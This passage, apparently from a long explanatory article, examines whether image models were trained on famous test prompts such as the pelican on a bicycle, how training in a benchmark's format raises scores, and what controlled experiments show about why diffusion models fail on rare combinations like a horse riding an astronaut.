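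Suppose the models average 3.0 on the pelican on a bicycle, and one of them usually scores 0.4 above average. We would expect it to score 3.4. If it scored 4.4 but had no special advantage with pelicans on boats or cats on bicycles, c would be 1.0, which would be a reason to suspect that its developer had trained it on the famous prompt.

Castillo found nothing like that.

| Advantage over the average model | Lowest or highest estimates | Significant results |
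|---|---|---|
| Pelicans | −0.11 to +0.14 | none |
| Bicycles | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| The exact combination | highest +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | none |

Gemini's result with bicycles would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time in a single test, but Castillo ran 21 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would cross the usual 5 per cent threshold about two times in three, even if no company had trained its model on the famous prompts. After the standard correction for running many tests, Gemini's result is no longer significant.

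Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other combination. But 81 per cent of all the bicycle pictures faced right, perhaps because photographers like to show the side with the chain. Of the 21 herons on bicycles, 19 faced right. At that rate, all 21 pelicans would face right about one time in eight, and with 48 combinations it isn't surprising that one had every picture facing right. Recurring details were also common in other combinations. Every picture of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38 per cent of otters on planes wore scarves.

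Willison (2026) called Castillo's study excellent and admitted that his own checks had been random and far less diligent.

### What the study could have missed

The confidence intervals were wide, about 0.6 points either way on average on a 1-to-5 scale, because each model drew the famous pair only three times. A real boost of 0.6 points would be statistically significant only about half the time, and a boost would have to be nearly 0.9 points to be detected four times out of five. Castillo's results are therefore evidence against a large boost, but they provide little evidence either way about a small one.

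One judge gave all the scores, and Castillo didn't check how consistently it scored the same picture. The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. A general bias toward Terra's style would raise all of Terra's scores, so it would affect m rather than c. Random scoring errors are a bigger problem because they make a real boost harder to detect.

The regression also compares each model with the others. If all seven companies had trained on the pelican equally, all the benefit would have gone into d, as though the drawing were easy, and c would have been zero for everyone. The only evidence against this is that the pelican ranked only 42nd, when a large boost shared by all the models would probably have lifted it higher.

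Castillo's own main reservation is that the study can't detect practice on SVG drawing in general, or on animals and vehicles in particular. If a company had its model draw thousands of such scenes, all 48 scores would rise, and the results would look like those of a model that draws well without that practice. In the terms of the earlier table, Castillo tested the famous prompt and its close relatives, but no unrelated prompts. Adding some floor plans or knitting diagrams to the grid would have helped.

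### Training in a benchmark's format

Researchers openly train image models on particular types of prompt, and their papers show how much this can raise a score.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to do well on GenEval. They used GenEval's own scripts to make new prompts from the same templates, and removed any that matched a test prompt, even with the two objects in a different order. For each training prompt the model drew a group of pictures, and GenEval's software scored them. The program then compared each picture's score R with the others in its group,

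A = (R − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and adjusted the model to make pictures with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Near misses earned partial credit. If the prompt asked for four apples, a picture with five scored 0.75. The team also chose the mixture of prompts to suit the model's weaknesses, with seven in every 17 about position and none about single objects.

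The model's GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95. The same software scored the pictures in training and in the final test, so some of the gain may come from learning to suit that software. Because it rejected many of Nano Banana's correct pictures, a model that reaches 0.95 has probably learned, among other things, to draw objects in a way the software easily recognises.

*dFlowGRPO* (2026) tested whether such practice carries over to new objects. It divided GenEval's 80 kinds of object into 60 for training and 20 for testing, so that no test object appeared in a training prompt. The score on the 20 new objects still rose from 0.56 to 0.77. The score for position more than doubled, from 0.32 to 0.71, while the score for single objects rose only from 0.74 to 0.76. The model had become much better at arranging objects but only slightly better at drawing them.

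The same kind of training works on GenEval 2, the harder replacement. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) wrote 50,000 practice prompts for it, excluding any that matched one of the 800 official prompts in scene or wording. For example, if an official prompt had a cat to the left of a dog, they would not train on a dog to the right of a cat, because the scene is the same. Over three runs, Qwen-Image-2.1 improved from 13.3 to 40.4 on the benchmark's stricter average.

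Wu and colleagues used an AI critic to describe what was wrong with a picture, and another model to turn the criticism into a more explicit prompt. They gave the explicit prompt to a copy of the image model and the plain prompt to the original, then trained the original to bring its predictions closer to the copy's. They did not use the benchmark's marks for training, so the model had no direct way to learn the marking software's quirks.

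Much of the gain seems to come from ability the model already had. Before any training, one round of criticism and a second attempt raised its score from 13.3 to 36.9. In one run, the team trained a version on prompts that a language model had rewritten without seeing any picture. That version reached 32.4, compared with 39.4 for the version that learned from criticism, so most of the improvement didn't require criticism of the pictures. The model mainly had to learn to treat a terse prompt like a detailed one. In 2022, Neyshabur got Imagen to put the horse on top by rewording the prompt, and this training makes that kind of rewording unnecessary.

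The benefit was much smaller for Qwen-Image-2512, which rose from 31.9 to 35.1. On subsets of 500 prompts, its scores also fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 where it had originally done well.

Practice can have worse side effects. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method designed partly to limit how far a model drifts from what it could do before. The paper compares this method with earlier ones, including Flow-GRPO, on pictures that FLUX.1-dev generated from GenEval 2 prompts. The earlier methods visibly reduced image quality, and the new one did less damage.

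### Whether this counts as generalisation

There is a good case that a model which learns from practising similar prompts has gained a real ability. If it correctly places 20 kinds of object it never practised with, it has not memorised the answers. Children learn long multiplication by practising sums of the same form as those in the exam, and we still accept the exam as a fair test because the numbers are different. If image models couldn't put one thing above another, and practice taught them to, then they can do it now.

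The case against is that people chose improbable prompts because nobody had prepared a model for them, so success suggested that the model would cope with other scenes it hadn't been prepared for. A model trained on 50,000 prompts in a benchmark's format has been prepared for that format, so its score no longer supports this wider conclusion. The dFlowGRPO test used new objects, but the sentence patterns, relations and marking software were the same as in training.

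Both sides can accept all the results because they disagree about how far a case must be from the training data to count as generalisation. These models generalise to new objects and new combinations within a format, but whether they generalise to other formats is largely untested. Liu and colleagues tested their model on DrawBench, whose prompts are much more varied, and found that picture quality stayed about the same and automatic preference scores rose. This test mostly checks whether training damaged the model, and doesn't show whether the model now puts things in the right place when a prompt is worded differently. Wu and colleagues trained separate versions for GenEval, GenEval 2 and lettering, so their results can't show whether training on one helps with another.

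How a model learned to draw a cat above a bus matters to anyone who uses its GenEval score to measure AI progress, though not to someone who just wants the picture. In 2023, a rise of 32 points would have suggested a better model all round. After training like Liu's, the same rise may reflect one newly practised skill.

### Private and fresh prompts

Testers can guard against this by keeping some prompts secret, as Willison does. But other people can't check a result until he publishes the prompt, as he did with the flamingo, and then it is no longer secret. Sending a prompt to a company's servers also gives the company a copy. A model with downloadable weights, like the Qwen model on Willison's laptop, avoids this because the prompt can stay on the tester's computer.

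Testers can also generate fresh prompts for each test. GenEval's 80 kinds of object make 6,320 ordered pairs, which with four directions (left, right, above and below) give more than 25,000 prompts about position alone. A developer could have trained on next month's random selection only by covering a large part of the list. But Liu and colleagues made their training prompts with the same scripts that would produce such a selection. Fresh prompts from a known template therefore guard against memorised answers, but not against training on other prompts of the same type.

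To detect whether a model was trained on pictures of animals on vehicles in general, a tester needs a different type of prompt. In April 2026 Willison asked several models for an opossum on an e-scooter, which is still an animal on a vehicle. In October he asked Gemini 4 Argon for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars. That prompt is better for this purpose because it has no vehicle and depends on clothing, an action and a place, though one drawing from one model can't show much.

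A tester can't know in advance how hard a new type of prompt is, because it has no track record. The best solution is to give it to both old and new models. If an old model fails on both the pelican and the armadillo, and a new one succeeds on both, training for the pelican is unlikely to explain the improvement. This only works while the old models are still available. Continued access is less certain for models that only their company can run, such as DALL-E 2, than for Stable Diffusion, which anyone who saved a copy can still run.

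## Experiments with known training data, and theories of why rare combinations fail

A new prompt can still describe a scene that was in a model's training data, and companies don't publish that data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models on pictures they choose, so they know exactly which combinations are new.

Suppose a researcher trains a diffusion model on thousands of pictures of red circles, blue circles and red squares. Each picture has a two-digit label instead of a caption. The first digit gives the colour (0 for red, 1 for blue) and the second gives the shape (0 for a circle, 1 for a square), so the training labels are 00, 10 and 01. The researcher then enters 11, the label for a blue square.

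The model can't copy a blue square, because it has never seen one. If it has learned that one digit sets the colour and the other the shape, it will draw a blue square. If it has learned three separate pictures for three labels, it may draw a blue circle, a red square or a mess. Both ways of learning fit the training data perfectly, so the researcher can only distinguish them by testing the model on the new label. There is no text to encode, so a text encoder can't be the cause of a failure.

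Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied one way a network could succeed. If its internal vector for each picture is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, then

v(blue square) = v(blue circle) + v(red square) − v(red circle),

and the three familiar pictures determine the new one. They proved that a network with vectors like this needs to see only two combinations for each colour and each shape to get all the others right. They worked with models that recognise pictures, and real ones only partly had this structure. More pictures of the same combinations didn't help the models they trained themselves, but a greater variety of combinations did.

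### Why success can come suddenly

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, ran an experiment much like the one with the blue square. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle that was either red or blue and either large or small, which makes eight kinds. The researchers trained a diffusion model on 5,000 pictures of four kinds: a starting kind and three that each differed from it in one property. Of the four kinds they left out, three were one change away from the nearest training picture, and the small blue triangle was two changes away.

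The model learned the training kinds first. At around the 20th pass through the data, it began to use the right colour when drawing kinds that were one change away from those. The small blue triangle appeared suddenly at around the 40th pass. The model eventually got every combination right, so a diffusion model can recombine parts it has only seen separately.

The improvement is sudden because Okawa and colleagues scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. If a model gets shape and size each right 99 per cent of the time but colour only 5 per cent of the time, its score is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. If its colour accuracy then rises to 95 per cent, the score jumps to 0.93, even though its accuracy on shape and size hasn't changed. In the experiment, the model learned colour last.

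Okawa and colleagues also worked out a simple model of this. If a network has a chance p of learning each skill at every step, and never forgets one, the chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1, the chance of having a single skill reaches 90 per cent after 22 steps. Four skills take 35 steps and sixteen take 48. A prompt that needs sixteen skills therefore becomes possible not long after one that needs four, so a model could go fairly quickly from failing most complicated prompts to passing many of them.

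The formula assumes that the skills are independent, but another of their experiments shows that this assumption can fail badly. They chose four kinds of training image so that one digit of the label was 1 only for small triangles. The model then drew small triangles whenever that digit was 1, even when another digit specified a circle. This resembles the way a horse always appears underneath its rider. Further training on the missing kinds didn't fix the error, and sometimes erased what the model had already learned.

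### How many combinations a model needs to see

Later experiments confirm that diffusion models can recombine parts, but only when the training data covers enough of the possible combinations. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied how many of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours the model saw, separately from the number of pictures. With the total number of pictures fixed, training on more combinations raised the model's accuracy on the unseen ones. Showing it more pictures of each combination had no consistent effect.

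Accuracy on new combinations seemed to depend on how many colours the model had seen each shape in. With two colours per shape, it was near 40 per cent. With four, it was between 59 and 100 per cent, and with six or more it was always 100. The model thus needed more colours per shape than the two that Uselis and colleagues proved to be enough for a recognition model with ideal vectors.

Other pairs of properties were harder. The table shows how often the model got the second property right in combinations it had not seen, after training on a quarter, a half or three quarters of all combinations.

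| Properties combined | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Shape and size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Count and shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

The last row never improved, mostly because the model drew objects that touched and merged into one.

The model had more trouble going beyond the range of its training data than recombining it. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, it could draw circles up to about 4 pixels larger, then began to fail. More training pictures didn't extend this range. Drawing a wine glass filled to the brim may have been the same kind of problem.

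A picture of one coloured shape also lacks most of what makes improbable prompts difficult. For *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models on scenes of up to ten objects. In one task, a sphere and a cube could each have any of ten colours, and the team left between 10 and 80 of the 100 combinations out of the training data. In other tasks, they combined colours with numbers of objects, or with the direction from one sphere to another.

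Accuracy on unseen combinations fell as the researchers left more of them out of the training data. Training on more pictures, up to 100,000, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Accuracy fell least for colours and most for directions. The model tended to draw purple objects as red or blue, and its counts were usually off by one, so it had learned roughly what was wanted. Its errors about direction had no clear pattern.

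This qualifies the success Okawa and colleagues reported. Jeong and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly used single objects and continuous properties such as exact shades, which give a model a dense sample of combinations to learn from. They call the failure "a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models", which goes further than their evidence, because their networks were small and each direction had its own unrelated label, so the labels didn't show which angles were close to each other.

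A model that fails to draw a combination may still have learned something about it. The method in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) searches a trained model for patterns that match the parts of a new combination, then uses them to guide the drawing without retraining. Its results suggest that the model had already encoded the unseen combinations. The training of Qwen-Image by Wu and colleagues also suggested this.

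### How often the parts occur

With public collections of web pictures, researchers can at least count how often something appears. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, did this for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, in five collections. They compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of which were image generators. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

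performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples).

If going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a bird raises accuracy by ten points, gaining another ten points will take a total of 100,000 examples. Over two thirds of the concepts studied were extremely rare in the data. On a test of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake, versions of CLIP (the model that matches pictures with text) scored up to 20 points lower than on a standard test. The gap was smaller for the most capable versions.

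The evidence is stronger for image recognition than for image generation. The main result for image generators concerned how attractive the pictures were, though Udandarao and colleagues report similar trends when people rated how well pictures matched their prompts. Improbable prompts also combine familiar things, such as horses and astronauts, so the relevant question is whether a model also does worse when two common things rarely appear together.

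Two studies of CLIP give differing results on this. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP on real photographs containing sets of objects that had never all appeared together in the training data. CLIP was nearly as good at finding these photographs from their captions as at finding familiar combinations. Its success depended on how common the individual objects were in the training data, measured by the geometric mean of their example counts. For two objects with 100 and 10,000 examples, that mean is 1,000.

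Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how much more often two words share a caption than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

Qu and Xie had the image model Flux.1-dev draw 200,000 pairs of things and asked CLIP to name the main object in each picture. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the rarest 5 per cent of pairs than for the most common 5 per cent. Larger versions of CLIP narrowed the gap only slightly. Some of the gap may be due to Flux drawing rare pairs badly, but a gap of 10 points remained when they pasted small pictures of unlikely objects into real photographs.

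The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. To find a photograph from its caption, CLIP may only need to recognise the objects one by one. Naming the main object is harder when something unexpected is beside it. Also, the new combinations in the first study came from ordinary photographs and were probably less strange.

Neither measure can explain the most famous failure, "a horse riding an astronaut". This scene is rare because the horse is the rider, but any count of words or pairs gives it the same score as "an astronaut riding a horse".

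### Text encoders that can ignore word order

One explanation for the failures of 2022 is that the text encoder never passed on who was riding whom. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions. In each round of training, CLIP gets a batch of pictures and their captions. For a picture x with the correct caption y, the error is

−log [ exp(s(x, y)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(x, yⱼ)/τ) ],

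where s measures similarity, τ is a scaling factor, and the sum covers every caption in the batch. The error is small when the right caption scores far above the others.

A batch with a picture of an astronaut on a horse will mostly contain captions about kitchens, shoes and football, so the words "astronaut" and "horse" are enough to pick out the right caption. CLIP would need word order only if the same batch included "a horse riding an astronaut", which almost never happens.

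Tests with such competing captions support this. *A Visual Leap in CLIP Compositionality Reasoning through Generation of Counterfactual Sets* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP chose the caption with the right relation 59.9 per cent of the time, when guessing between two captions would give 50. Its score rose to 85.7 per cent after it was trained on sets of pictures and captions that differed in one element, such as the colour of a cat or which side of a dog the cat was on.

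That score needs some caution, because several earlier methods also did well on this test. Jia and colleagues note that models trained on altered captions can learn how the test makes its wrong answers, and then do poorly on a test built another way. Their own method changes the pictures as well as the words, which should make this shortcut harder to learn. But they measured only caption matching, so the result doesn't show that an image generator would draw better with the improved encoder.

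Google tried a different solution in Imagen, whose encoder was a large language model trained only on text. This seemed to help with counting, lettering and relative position. But a better encoder was not enough, since people in Google's own comparison rated Imagen slightly below DALL-E 2 on the difficult prompts from Marcus, Davis and Aaronson, and Imagen at first failed to draw a horse riding an astronaut.

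Experiments that used labels instead of text support the same conclusion. Jeong and colleagues gave their models the colour and direction directly, and the models still failed on new combinations. So the drawing network can fail even when it receives an accurate request.

### The pull of common scenes

Malakouti and Kovashka found that models could draw a mouse chasing a boy but not a mouse chasing a cat, which suggests that the drawing network may receive a clear request and still produce a more usual picture. Familiar nouns don't fully explain this, since replacing them with descriptions helped only a little in tests by Lei and colleagues.

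Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *DCR*, tried to measure and cancel the pull toward common combinations in video models, which have the same problem. When prompted for a snowy beach, Mochi produced a sunny one without snow. In their method, a language model first rewrites the prompt as its most common counterpart, such as "a tropical beach". Given only the rewritten prompt, Mochi produced a video much like its failed snowy beach.

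At each step of drawing, their method compares two directions. The first is ordinary guidance towards the request, and the second is weaker guidance towards the common scene:

g = w · (ε̂(request) − ε̂(empty))

h = w′ · (ε̂(common scene) − ε̂(empty)), with w′ below w.

The difference d = h − g points from the request towards the common scene. If g has a component in the same direction as d, the program reduces that component by replacing g with g − λd. It does this only between 20 and 80 per cent of the way through, because making the change from the start spoiled the layout.

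On 400 rare but possible scenes, the share of videos that reverted to the common version fell from 47 to 31 per cent. Simply telling Mochi to avoid the common scene reduced the share only to 44 per cent and often produced nearly black frames, because avoiding a tropical beach, for example, also means avoiding the beach in a snowy beach scene.

This is fairly good evidence that the pull exists and that a program can weaken it without retraining the model. But GPT-4o judged the videos, and a model from the same family had written the common versions, with no human check. Another video model, HunyuanVideo, reverted 38 per cent of the time without the method, so using a better model gave more than half the improvement that the method did. The prompts mostly combined a thing with a setting or a property, and Kang and Zwicker leave relations, such as who rides whom, for later work.

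### What captions leave out

A model can learn relations from captions only if the captions mention them. People who post a photograph of a rider seldom write that the person is on top. Many web captions do not even describe the objects. Udandarao and colleagues looked for concepts in pictures and captions separately, and found that the picture and its caption had none in common in 5 per cent of the pairs in one collection and 36 per cent in another.

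In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained small models on simple shapes with three properties, randomly leaving each property out of the labels 10 per cent of the time. This was enough to make the models typically fail on some new combinations, even though the test labels were complete. Replacing exact values with rough ones, such as "red" for a particular shade, also made the results less stable. The results were worst when the labels were both incomplete and rough, as ordinary captions are.

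Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, got a similar result with the number of objects. All the models trained on the same pictures of one to three objects. A model whose labels marked every object's place on a grid could draw up to seven objects in the right places, at least some of the time, while one whose labels marked only one object per picture could draw only two. Another model was given every object's place as a list instead of on a grid, and it could draw no more than three.

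An obvious remedy is better captions. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on long descriptions written by another model, and DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 in Alexander's bet and in the test by Fu and colleagues. OpenAI also changed other things between the two models, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the captions. DALL-E 3 still had trouble with a mouse chasing a cat. Fuller captions don't add new pictures to the training data, and hardly any existing pictures show that scene.

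### Drawing the parts separately

Bradley's models suggest why planning a layout before drawing can help. Suppose a picture divides into regions, each with its own instruction. Then its probability is a product:

p(picture | c₁, …, cₖ) = p · p(region 1 | c₁) · … · p(region k | cₖ).

Bradley proved that this holds exactly when the correct noise prediction for each pixel depends only on the pixel's region and that region's instruction. A network that has learned to work this way can add a fourth object as easily as a third. The model that reached seven objects worked this way, unlike the ones that failed. When Bradley rebuilt a failing model so that each part of the picture could respond only to nearby instructions, it went from two objects to nine.

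Jia and colleagues used the same idea to make their training pictures, because image models were too unreliable at drawing relations without help. A language model chose a position for each object, and the image model drew the objects as separate blocks. At first the image model followed a separate description for each block, and later it followed the description of the whole scene, which blended the blocks together. Jeong and colleagues found that even fixing the possible positions on a simple grid greatly improved counting.

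A layout turns "a horse riding an astronaut" into a horse in the upper part of the picture and an astronaut in the lower part. This specifies which one is on top, but riding also requires the two bodies to fit together, which separate regions can't describe. Checking the finished picture may catch what the layout missed, as it did in the system by Mun and colleagues. A chat model can also do some of the planning in words by rewriting the prompt, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on GenOlympiad.

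### From coloured shapes to large models

Okawa and colleagues compared their small models to the mice and fruit flies used in biology, which are useful for finding mechanisms but not for treating patients. They repeated the experiment on photographs of celebrities, varying gender, smile and hair colour. The order of learning was partly the same, though some combinations never reached full accuracy in the time available.

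Checks on larger models have given mixed results. When Jeong and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 further on 1,500 captioned pictures, it got better at spatial relations but worse at counting, although its training error fell for both. Counting had also been unstable in their small models when data was limited. Sethi and colleagues tested eight ready-made image models and found that none followed a requested size, while the best got 58 per cent of counts right. Bradley found little sign in SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, that each part of the picture depended on only a few words, but did find some evidence of such a division in the network's internal features.

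At least one result from small models does not seem to carry over directly to larger ones. Farid and colleagues found that models which predict a picture as a series of discrete tokens recombined properties much worse than diffusion models did. But Parti, which predicts tokens, did better than Stable Diffusion in Alexander's first round of testing. The two models differed in many other ways, which may have mattered more.

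Real training data also cannot cover the combinations as a toy dataset can. For a single relation such as riding, 10,000 nouns make almost 100 million ordered pairs. Uselis and colleagues found that most noun-adjective combinations were missing even from a collection of 400 million captioned pictures. But in the tests with shapes and colours, six colours per shape were enough, and a large model's training data includes horses with far more than six kinds of companion, so a horse standing beside an astronaut should be easy to generate.

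A horse riding an astronaut may be harder because almost no pictures show a horse riding anything. A horse as rider could be more like a circle bigger than any in the training data than like a blue square, whose colour and shape the model has seen. None of these experiments tests that directly, but researchers could train a small model on pictures in which cats and dogs ride and carry each other but horses only carry, and then ask it for a horse riding a cat.
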